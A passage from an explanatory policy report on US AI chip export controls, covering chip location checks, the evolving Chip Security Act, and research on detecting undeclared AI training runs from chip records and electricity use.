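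Chips in use can also fail to respond for innocent reasons. Firewalls usually block unexpected messages from outside, so operators have to change their settings to let the check through. Some operators will keep sensitive computers off the internet, and others will have machines under repair.

If 500,000 exported chips were enrolled and 2% of them were silent in a given week for ordinary reasons, BIS would have 10,000 silent chips to explain, spread among many customers and too many to visit. A group of chips from one order going silent together would be more informative. The Georgia case involved 600 servers with controlled chips, or about 4,800 chips if each server held eight. If 4,800 chips from one order had all stayed silent for six months, officials would have had a specific buyer to question. Brass and Aarne also expected regulators to prefer monitoring groups of chips with the same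 buyer or shipper.

The method depends on each chip's key staying secret. If somebody extracted the key, another device in a permitted country could answer in the chip's place, and the landmark would record a valid result. Tee and Happel argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that this is a real risk when an adversary, such as a smuggler, physically possesses the chip. They propose identifying each chip by its measurable hardware characteristics, or "fingerprint", instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests. Fingerprinting would need to be as accurate across many thousands of nearly identical chips, and to stay accurate as they age.

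Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. If an operator in Malaysia stops renting to a local company and starts renting to a Chinese one, the chips stay in the same building and their replies to the check do not change. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* includes this point in a broader case against tracking, arguing that a chip's location reveals little unless officials also know who controls it. That goes too far for smuggling, where officials need to know which country a chip is in. The objection is sound for the November rule on rented chips, so officials will still need customer records.

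### China's questions about back doors

Foreign buyers may wonder what else a chip reports if it can report its location. China's cyber regulator raised this concern in the summer of 2025, months before news of the location software, when it met Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the company's chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's products. The accusation concerned the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market.

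Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors, which are hidden ways into a system, or kill switches, which let somebody disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of a bill that would require location checks, quotes the company's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia also argued that building back doors or kill switches into its chips would be a bad idea.

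The regulator's quoted statement contains no technical evidence, but American researchers had discussed such functions. Brass and Aarne considered disabling or slowing chips whose location nobody could confirm, and the later implementation plan also covered this option. These proposals were for future chips and do not show that Nvidia had built such functions into the H20.

A delay check does not need a back door or a kill switch. The landmark identifies the chip and measures how long it took to reply, but receives no information about the customer's data. When Nvidia introduced its software, it stressed that customers would install the agent themselves and that the agent could not switch off a chip.

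But Fleet Intelligence collects more than a location check needs, including power use, temperature and how busy each chip is. The MIT study cited by Heim and colleagues found that such measurements can help identify what kind of AI model a machine is running. A foreign company could therefore reasonably ask who has access to this data, even if it trusts that Nvidia can't shut down its chips.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to take these worries seriously, because customers who distrust its chips may turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, though Transformer noted that those suppliers were still far behind in quality and scale. Until November 2026, Nvidia could tell worried customers abroad that the software was optional, or at most a condition of becoming an official partner, but it can no longer say that to neoclouds outside the United States.

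## The Chip Security Act

Nvidia could drop its new location requirement for foreign neoclouds at any time, and other chipmakers don't have to follow it, whereas a law would bind them all. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to check on advanced AI chips after they go abroad. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times, and the versions differ considerably in what a chip would have to do.

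### The original bills

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before they were exported or changed hands abroad. The department could have required only techniques that were feasible when the bill became law, so companies would not have had to invent new ones. The bill covered the categories of advanced chips already in the export rules and computers containing those chips, with no exemption for chips sold for purposes other than AI.

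Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill a week later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven original cosponsors from both parties, including Bill Foster, the Democrat who later said Nvidia had privately told him it could locate its chips.

Under the Senate bill, anyone with an export licence or other authorisation would have to tell BIS promptly about "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. An exporter could therefore have to report a chip that never left its approved building in Malaysia if another company took it over. But exporters would only have to report what they learned, so an exporter that asked few questions would have little to report.

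Commerce and the Defense Department would then have had a year to study further mechanisms. If they found any worth adding, Commerce would have had to make them compulsory within another two years. Two of the required subjects went well beyond location. They were "workload verification", or checking what a chip computes, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, which could include disabling them remotely, since the Senate bill put no limit on kill switches.

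### From a feature of the chip to a count of chips

A U.S. House of Representatives draft of July 15, 2025 replaced "outfitted with" by "secured by" and gave examples of what would be acceptable:

- periodic audits or inventories at the chips' approved destination
- periodic certification by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that it still controls all its chips
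- a signal check against a trusted landmark server

Commerce could approve other methods if they established a chip's location "with significant confidence".

This removed most of the requirements for the chip itself. A chip with no location feature could comply if an auditor occasionally visited to count it. An American cloud company could certify the chips in its own foreign data centers. The draft also extended the deadline from 180 days to a year and let Commerce limit the law to products marketed for AI data centers.

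It was also the first version to mention kill switches. The bill was not to be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or "geofencing", which stops a chip from working outside a set area. The bill also did not direct Commerce to require location hardware on the chip.

In August, less than four months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, Huizenga prepared a similar text as an amendment to the previous year's defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) no longer listed workload verification (checking what chips compute) or changes to stolen chips among the subjects for officials to study.

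The August text was unfinished. It gave Commerce two years to complete the study but required a report on the results after one year. A bracketed note beside the clause on record-keeping read, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

### The committee's version

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute that replaced the bill's entire text on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro charges. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the substitute's main clauses. It kept the one-year deadline. A security mechanism now had to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern", but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

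The original bills would have required determining where a chip was, while the substitute would require determining only whether it was somewhere forbidden, which is easier to do with a signal check.

The substitute made the duty to report much stricter. The original bills would have required companies to report evidence of diversion. Under the substitute, they would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A company would therefore have to report a chip that was unresponsive for long enough, even without evidence that it had left a permitted country.

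This could produce many reports. In the earlier example, 10,000 of 500,000 enrolled chips were silent in a given week for ordinary reasons. Even if companies explained nine-tenths of those cases, BIS would receive reports on 1,000 chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would add work for only 10 full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Those employees would also have to write the regulations, process licences and look for unlicensed exporters.

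The office estimated that the new information duties would cost companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which a federal requirement counts as a major burden on business. This estimate is little guide to the cost of tracking, because the office does not count the conditions of an export licence as such a requirement.

The substitute also weakened the reporting requirement, which would cover only diversion to a destination of concern. A chip that passed to an unapproved user inside Malaysia would no longer trigger a report. Commerce would have two years instead of one to study improvements, and then "may" require them within a further two years, where the original bills used "shall". Rehman points out that better mechanisms might therefore take four years to become compulsory.

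The committee advanced the bill by a recorded vote of 42 to 0, according to the official entry reproduced in Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026). Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the same count. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) instead reported a voice vote, in which members call out together and nobody counts. Committees often hold a voice vote first and a recorded one later in the same meeting, which may explain the difference.

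### The amendment of June 2026

Huizenga revised the act again as an amendment to the House's fiscal 2027 defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, would require Commerce to begin a study on the day the law takes effect, report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and finish them within a year. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, perhaps requiring signal checks where smuggling is common and audits elsewhere.

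The amendment limits the law to chips and computers designed or marketed for data centers, and excludes general-purpose processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. It defines a destination of concern as any country under a US arms embargo, or any other country that Commerce names. Software on existing chips would be acceptable for checking location, and the amendment does not direct Commerce to require a method that needs physical changes to the hardware.

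Two changes gave Commerce more freedom to require little. The new rules "may" include the duty to report, which the committee's text made compulsory. And Commerce has to require security mechanisms only as far as is consistent with its own recommendations to Congress, so it could keep the requirements minimal by recommending very little. It could also waive any part of the law, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips.

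| | Introduced, May 2025 | Drafts, July and August 2025 | Committee, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| Requirement | Chips "outfitted with" location verification | Audit, certification or signal check | A way to verify whether chips went to a forbidden destination | The same, as far as Commerce recommends |
| Duty to report | On credible information about a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | The same | Whenever a check fails to rule out diversion | Commerce may impose the committee's version |
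| Later mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

### Into the defense bill

The sponsors wanted to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress passes that act every year. According to *Tech* (2026), a news item that Indiana senator Jim Banks's office posted on his website, the Senate's version was due to include the Chip Security Act through a "manager's amendment", a package of changes that senior senators agree on in advance. The item is dated July 15, the day after Democrats voted against opening debate on the defense bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran.

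When *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two defense bills in October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) identifies the bills as H.R. 8800 and S. 4784 and describes the House and Senate as already working to reconcile them.

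Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, during the Megaspeed scandal, and returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the company's board. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scandal prompted a push in Congress to add stricter export controls to the defense bill.

On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the Chip Security Act needed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who said House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the act in the defense bill, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, and who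 expected its text within days.

The final fiscal 2027 defense bill was set to include the Chip Security Act, but as of December 4 the bill's text was not public and Congress had not passed it. Eastland's sources said the three bills had undergone "minimal changes", which left it unclear whether the final text required reporting, as the committee wanted, or made it optional, as in the June amendment. Her summary mentions "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that companies could still comply by counting chips.

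The defense act has passed every year for half a century. If it became law in December 2026, the one-year deadline would fall in December 2027. If it failed, the sponsors would have to start again in January 2027 in a new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers.

### The case for the bill

The sponsors mainly argue that the United States cannot enforce export limits without knowing where the exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes its chairman, Brian Mast, as saying that exporters of advanced chips "need confidence that they don't end up" with the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, who leads the House committee on China, presented the bill as a way to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan in a statement that Bill Huizenga's office published. The administration had not taken a public position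 on the bill by mid-July.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that China smuggles chips because its own are far behind. It quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who said the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If he is right, each smuggled chip would be hard for China to replace.

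Supporters also say the bill would let the United States export more chips. CAIS Action Fund argues that officials who can't track chips must either block sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling. BIS now requires licences for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, which is an example of the first choice. But the bill would not relax any of these controls. Each full version only requires Commerce to give Congress any recommendations it has for more flexibility.

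Nvidia opposed mandatory tracking but now offers its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which it promoted as a "new piece of technology" after Huang's Senate hearing. If Commerce accepted Fleet Intelligence as a security mechanism, Nvidia could already meet the requirement, while competitors without such a product would have to build or buy one. The bill's signal check uses a "trusted" landmark server, but the bill does not specify who may run it. If Commerce trusted servers run by Nvidia, the company would be verifying its own sales and could lose a customer if it found diversion.

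### Objections from industry

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically possible. Trade associations wanted it "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law required it. CAIS Action Fund replies that a system can't be tested worldwide if its opponents block it until it has been tested worldwide. It also quotes Nvidia's own statement that location software was "technically feasible to develop".

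Since Nvidia's software came out, the claim that tracking is infeasible has been hard to defend, but the objection that it is untested is stronger because Nvidia has published no error rates. CAIS Action Fund says a signal check can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). A delay measurement can guarantee that only if the chip's signed reply comes back within 0.8 milliseconds, which requires a landmark very close by. But the bill doesn't require that precision, and companies could use audits where the network is too slow.

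The associations also pointed out that many data centers are "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks for security, and can't answer a signal check. Since July 2025 the bill has allowed for this by accepting audits and certification, which make the law workable for such sites but also easier to evade. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. The replica servers in the Supermicro case are an example of such preparation. Commerce could still insist on surprise visits, because the definition doesn't require it to give notice.

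The 2025 drafts of the bill and the June 2026 amendment provide only that the bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch. They don't prohibit Commerce from requiring one under another law, and the June amendment adds that it leaves the department's other enforcement powers untouched. This wording is weaker than CAIS Action Fund's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. A foreign buyer could still reasonably take some comfort from the kill-switch clause, since the original Senate bill had ordered a study of altering stolen chips.

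Critics also worry about government surveillance. The group answers that location data would stay with companies, which would contact the authorities only about diversion or tampering. But each full version of the bill, including the June amendment, lets Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current end user, and demand the information needed for it. The government could hold a good deal of data on foreign customers, though the bill gives it no live feed.

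The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. McGuire's figures weaken this argument for now, because a customer that refused an American chip would have to settle for a much slower one. Commerce could also use the June amendment's waiver if foreign chips improved. But two weeks before the final agreement, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) still urged lawmakers to pass a defense bill that did not harm the AI chip industry.

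### What the government would learn about compute

The bill addresses the third of the four assumptions behind the early proposals, that officials can know where a chip is after its sale. How much they would learn depends on choices the bill leaves to the Commerce Department. If the department chose to keep the optional record and required frequent signal checks, it would have something close to the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discussed, at least for chips exported under the new rules. If it accepted yearly certificates from the companies that own the chips, it would learn little more than it knows now. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI.

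Such a record would also supply the hardware half of the accounting that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020, but it would not show how the chips were used. If Commerce confirmed that a foreign data center held 20,000 H100s, enough for about six training runs at the European threshold in 90 days, the location record would be the same whether the chips had done six such runs, done one, or only answered customers' queries. CAIS Action Fund presents this limit as reassurance, writing that the bill verifies "where chips are, not what they compute". The bill therefore does nothing to support the fourth assumption, that outsiders can check what a cluster computes. The original bills included a study of workload verification, which would at least have made officials look for a method.

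The June amendment also rules out applying the law's requirements to chips in the United States, where most of the largest known clusters are, including the top three on Epoch AI's list, in Tennessee, Indiana and Texas. An American developer could train a model of any size there without the Chip Security Act requiring a report.

The requirement also doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies design and make for use in China. It would not apply at Huawei's Horinger site, because the chips there would not be American exports. The amendment addresses foreign chips only as competition, by requiring Commerce to assess them every year. Chips exported before the rules take effect would also be exempt, unless someone later moved them to another country or transferred them within one. Chips already smuggled into China would stay hidden.

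The bill also does little about renting chips remotely, which doesn't move them from their approved locations. The June amendment has Commerce look for mechanisms that show whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. Congress's main answer to renting is in one of the two companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, which Eastland says includes provisions against Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers.

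## Detecting a training run from its electricity use

The Chip Security Act does not specify how an outsider could check what a cluster computes. Researchers have proposed that chips record their own computations and, more recently, that outsiders measure the chips' electricity use.

### Records kept by the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that would let a government check a training run without seeing the developer's data or model. The title refers to a language model from the AI company DeepMind. The system would work as follows:

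1. At random moments, firmware (software built into the chip) briefly pauses each chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. It also computes a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the copy, and stores the hash for inspectors.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data in order, the settings and regular copies of the whole model.
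3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each hash they find, the developer must supply the matching training record, and the inspectors test whether that record is genuine.
4. Governments track chips from the factory and keep a directory of their owners, so a developer can't train on chips that inspectors don't know about.

Repeating a whole run to test its record could cost as much as the original. Inspectors would instead choose a few pairs of saved copies, repeat only the training between them, and compare the results. Small hardware variations keep the numbers from matching exactly, so the test allows for a difference:

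distance between the developer's copy and the inspectors' copy < ε

The limit, ε, depends on how much the hardware normally varies and how many training steps the inspectors repeat. They would repeat these steps on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection that could leak the developer's data.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s spreads a run of about 10^25 FLOP over a year. At full speed the run needs only 314 chips, or about 0.3% of the total. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so nearly all of the 314 would hold evidence after a month. The chance that inspectors miss the run after examining n chips is then roughly:

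(1 − 0.003)^n

Examining about 770 chips in a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run. A run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP uses more chips, so a sample of 60 would be enough.

Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10^25 FLOP across a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. This chip stock would equal 30 million H100s, about 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate of all sales through 2025.

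### Which parts exist today

Some of the necessary hardware is now common. Many AI chips can reject firmware that their maker hasn't signed, and recent ones can attest to their own state. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed stronger security designs, their adoption in leading chips, and trusted clusters as work to be done. Only parts of the chip directory exist, such as the monthly export reports that BIS began requiring in November 2026.

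The test of the training record is the furthest from ready, and Shavit left it as an open problem. Earlier methods addressed the easier problem of proving who had trained a model, and researchers had already found ways to fool them. A developer hiding a forbidden run might also be willing to use more computing power to create a false record than to do the run itself.

Chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, are also a problem for Shavit's design. He knew of no straightforward way to tell such work apart from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt from the snapshots. The system could then show only that no forbidden run had taken place on the chips the owner let inspectors monitor.

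### Why researchers moved outside the chip

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence about what a cluster computes: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

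Sensors have two advantages over features inside the chip. Inspectors can add them to existing data centers, whereas chips with weak security might need replacing. Inspectors also don't have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which matters if the chips come from a rival country.

Chips already report their own power use and temperature, but the operator controls the software that reads those values. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator could falsify them. They therefore clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings per second. They recorded 930 five-second samples of the chip training and running 17 language models and doing 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier trained on these recordings separated training, inference and other work with 97%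 accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways to disguise training as inference. They tested whether the classifier could recognise each disguise after being given examples of the other three. It detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth only 48–88% of the time, but an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

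These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought it would probably be difficult to tell what kind of work chips were doing from their power use if a well-funded state was trying to mislead inspectors. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, and a site the size of Colossus 2 would need hundreds of thousands of probes to cover every chip. A meter on the power supply to a whole building would be much easier to install.

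### Why training has a rhythm

A site's average power use reveals little about its work, but training makes power use rise and fall about once a second. In each training step, the chips use a lot of power to calculate how to change the model, then draw less while they wait to exchange results. The next step can't begin until the slowest chip has finished, so thousands of chips stay in step and their power use rises and falls together.

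*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites published measurements indicating that calculation takes up 55–80% of each training step and that power falls by about 30% while the chips exchange results. If the chips in a run drew 100 megawatts while calculating, the site's demand would drop by about 30 megawatts and recover roughly once a second. Data center and grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

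Inference usually lacks this shared rhythm. Queries arrive at different times and differ in length, and servers constantly add new ones and remove finished ones. Power use can still vary widely, but not at one steady frequency.

Power draw rises and falls most with each training step when many chips work together. On a single A100, which doesn't have to wait for other chips, training steps changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

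### Following the rhythm at a site's meter

Companies keep power recordings from large AI data centers private, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site. One large job used 90% of the electricity for computing, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The operator declared that the large job was inference, but in half of the simulations it was training.

The speed of a real training run drifts as chips heat up or network links become congested. A test that looks for one fixed frequency can therefore lose the signal. The researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes. They divided each five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measured how strongly each frequency stood out in each frame. An algorithm then found the path through the frames with the highest score:

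score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) ÷ number of frames

Subtracting the jumps favours a signal that drifts slowly. Random fluctuations can also be strong, but a path that followed them would have to jump around, which would lower its score. The researchers set the alarm level so that 1% of recordings from honest sites would exceed it.

At that level, the method detected every training run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% when it was extreme. This was within four percentage points of the best possible test on the simulated data. The best fixed-frequency test detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

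A fairly simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second. When the researchers averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32% because the high-power and low-power phases of a training step largely cancelled out. A billing meter that records only total consumption would not show this alternation.

The study also tested eight ways for an operator to hide training, at 46 settings in all. The method still flagged at least 95% of five-minute recordings at 43 of them. The most effective of the eight hid 55% of recordings, and a variant of it hid 73%. Both made the model learn less from the same amount of computation, though neither slowed the chips down. In a trial, a very small language model needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality with the variant, and 267% more with the original version. If the lower figure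 held for a large model, hiding a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which would require almost twice as many chips or almost twice as much time.

### From five-minute alarms to a usable monitor

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute periods:

288 × 0.01 = 2.88

A compliant site would therefore set off about three false alarms a day. Across the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, inspectors would have to investigate about 285 a day. They would soon stop taking the alarms seriously, and an operator caught training could plausibly say the meter was wrong.

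Combining many periods solves most of this problem. At a detection rate of 96%, an undisguised run would set off about 276 alarms in a day, far more than the usual three false alarms. A run detectable in only 2% of periods would be much harder to recognise. It would set off about six alarms a day, and if false alarms occurred independently, an honest site would have six or more on about one day in fourteen.

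Kimpson and colleagues used a more flexible method than counting alarms. They compared the score for each five-minute period with 5,000 scores from simulated honest sites and calculated p, approximately the share of those scores that were at least as high. They then turned p into a factor:

e = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The monitor starts at 1, multiplies by each new factor, and raises an alarm if the product passes 1,000. An ordinary score, with p = 0.5, gives a factor of 0.71 and makes the product smaller. A score higher than all 5,000 gives a factor of about 35, so two in a row at the start would raise an alarm after ten minutes. If the periods are independent, an honest site has at most a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, however long the monitor runs.

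The monitor raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at honest sites. At the intended rate of 0.1%, inspectors who restarted the test daily at all 99 sites would get about one false alarm every ten days.

The researchers then simulated 200 runs, each lasting a day, that used the most effective hiding strategy. The monitor caught 44% of them within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% by the end of the day. Watching longer would have caught few of the remaining 13%, because nearly all of those runs looked too much like ordinary inference for evidence to build up.

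Even if a monitor correctly detected a rhythm in a site's power use, that would not prove the site was training a model. Some scientific calculations repeat in a similar rhythm, and so can inference on a large batch of text. A chip's power controls can also produce a regular signal. Inspectors could record these signals at each site and learn to discount them, but they would need access to the equipment. Permitted fine-tuning could also set off the monitor. Inspectors couldn't tell from the rhythm how many FLOP a run had used, so enforcing a legal compute threshold would require another measurement.

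### How much computation a meter could miss

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) investigated whether total energy use could be used to measure undeclared computing. In the paper's example, an operator declares how much work its chips have done, and an inspector who trusts the power meter wants to know how much more they could have done.

Inferring computation from electricity use requires knowing how much energy each operation uses, which varies widely. Measurements on an A100 GPU ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the number format made the biggest difference. Even 16-bit calculations ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. The same total energy use could therefore come from declared work that uses a lot of energy per operation, or from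 declared work that uses less plus hidden work.

The researchers express the hidden work as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in their declared format. It can't exceed the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = h × d + b

time limit = (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of the chips' capacity that the declared work uses, and d is the uncertainty in the energy used per declared operation, divided by the energy used by the least energy-intensive hidden operation. The term b allows for uncertainty about idle power and other overheads, and g is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. More declared work makes the energy figures more uncertain but leaves less time for hidden work, so the inspector's worst case occurs at an intermediate value of h.

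For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work, the A100 measurements give d = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 2.14. The overhead term, b, is 0.26, and g is 2 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast. The two limits meet when declared work uses 42% of capacity:

0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

0.58 × 2 = 1.16

The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to up to 116% of the chips' declared capacity. The share can exceed 100% because the hidden operations are faster than the declared ones. This is a cautious upper bound, and the study doesn't establish that an operator could reach it. But in a test on an A100, a run with hidden work equal to 41% of capacity used the same energy as a run with no hidden work.

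At full speed, 10,000 A100s could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 16-bit operations in 90 days, so 41% would be about 10^25, the European threshold. The comparison somewhat understates the meter's usefulness, because the researchers don't consider 8-bit calculations practical for training a leading model from scratch. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, the upper bound falls to 66%, which for this cluster would still be more than 10^25 operations.

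Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty with other evidence. Each row below adds to the one above:

| What inspectors know or assume | Upper bound on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The total energy, the amount of declared work and its number format | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it on their own chips | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two language-model workloads that the researchers measured | 7.1% |
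| The chips were active throughout, so their idle power can't have been as low as that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

With an upper bound of 5.9%, an operator could hide only about 1.4 × 10^24 operations on the 10,000 A100s in 90 days. But to repeat the declared work accurately, inspectors must know how fast the operator's chips were running, and no method of checking this is ready for use. Without such a method, the second step reduces the upper bound only to about 100%. For now, energy totals can supplement but not replace the accounting that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

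### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that doesn't require inspectors to predict how someone might disguise training. Inspectors record the chip's supply current while it does the work its operator has declared. A monitor then flags any current that looks different from that recording.

He recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single H200 with a small language model. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. He divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 features of its electrical signal. An algorithm learned the patterns of declared work without any examples of training, then scored how unusual each new window was. He used separate recordings of declared work to set the score at which a window counted as suspicious.

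The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five successive windows were suspicious. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. During 8.8 hours of declared work, it raised one false alarm.

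But the chip was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no false alarms during declared inference, but it observed less than half an hour of it, which is too short to rule out a rate as high as about six an hour. A busy site might therefore have anywhere from almost none to about 150 false alarms a day per chip, and narrowing that range would require longer recordings.

The method also depends on the quality of the reference recordings. When Kimpson left all idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which inspectors would notice at once.

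Other errors can disable the monitor without any sign of trouble. In one test, training made up 7% of the recordings the algorithm used to learn what was normal, and the monitor then failed to flag any similar training. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so it would have appeared to work normally. An honest mistake can have the same effect. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes when the recordings used for learning left out idle time but those used to set the alarm level included it.

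Inspectors can guard against this by running some known training and confirming that the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It would not expose every fault, because another corrupted monitor still flagged ordinary training but missed a disguised form. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings. The recordings should also span several days, since a monitor using a short reference from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

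An alarm means only that the chip is doing something its operator did not declare. The method suits a data center that runs a few fixed services. It would be harder to use at a cloud company whose customers change their work constantly, because every new kind of work would need its own recording. Kimpson didn't test how quickly the amount of recording would grow.

### From experiments to inspections

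None of the three studies by Kimpson and his colleagues measured a large cluster in operation. The site-level study used simulated power, and the other two measured individual chips, whereas a large training run uses thousands. Their training workloads did not include reinforcement learning, which may produce a less regular rhythm. All three are preprints from October and November 2026 with the same lead author, and independent groups have had little time to check them. Kimpson has published his chip recordings, which will make that easier.

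Batteries and other energy storage inside a data center can also weaken the signal. Some operators may install storage to protect the grid from rapid swings in demand, and a meter on the grid side of it might record a nearly steady load. Inspectors could put a second meter closer to the chips, but they would need more access to the building.

All of these designs require the operator to let somebody install a meter and protect it from tampering. A meter also covers only the building it is attached to, so a meter at a declared site won't reveal an undeclared one, though satellite images or permits might. Monitoring a run spread across 20 locations would require meters at all 20.

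No international agreement requires such meters. The AI Act requires energy figures and Malaysia plans to collect them, but these are totals, which don't show the pattern of electricity use over time.

Before any law requires it, an AI company could let researchers meter the electricity used at a site during a training run it had announced. This would give them the measurements that the simulated study lacks. Baker and colleagues recommended pilot programmes with AI companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit outside evaluators. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to record training on many chips with an external meter, but they don't yet have the hardware.
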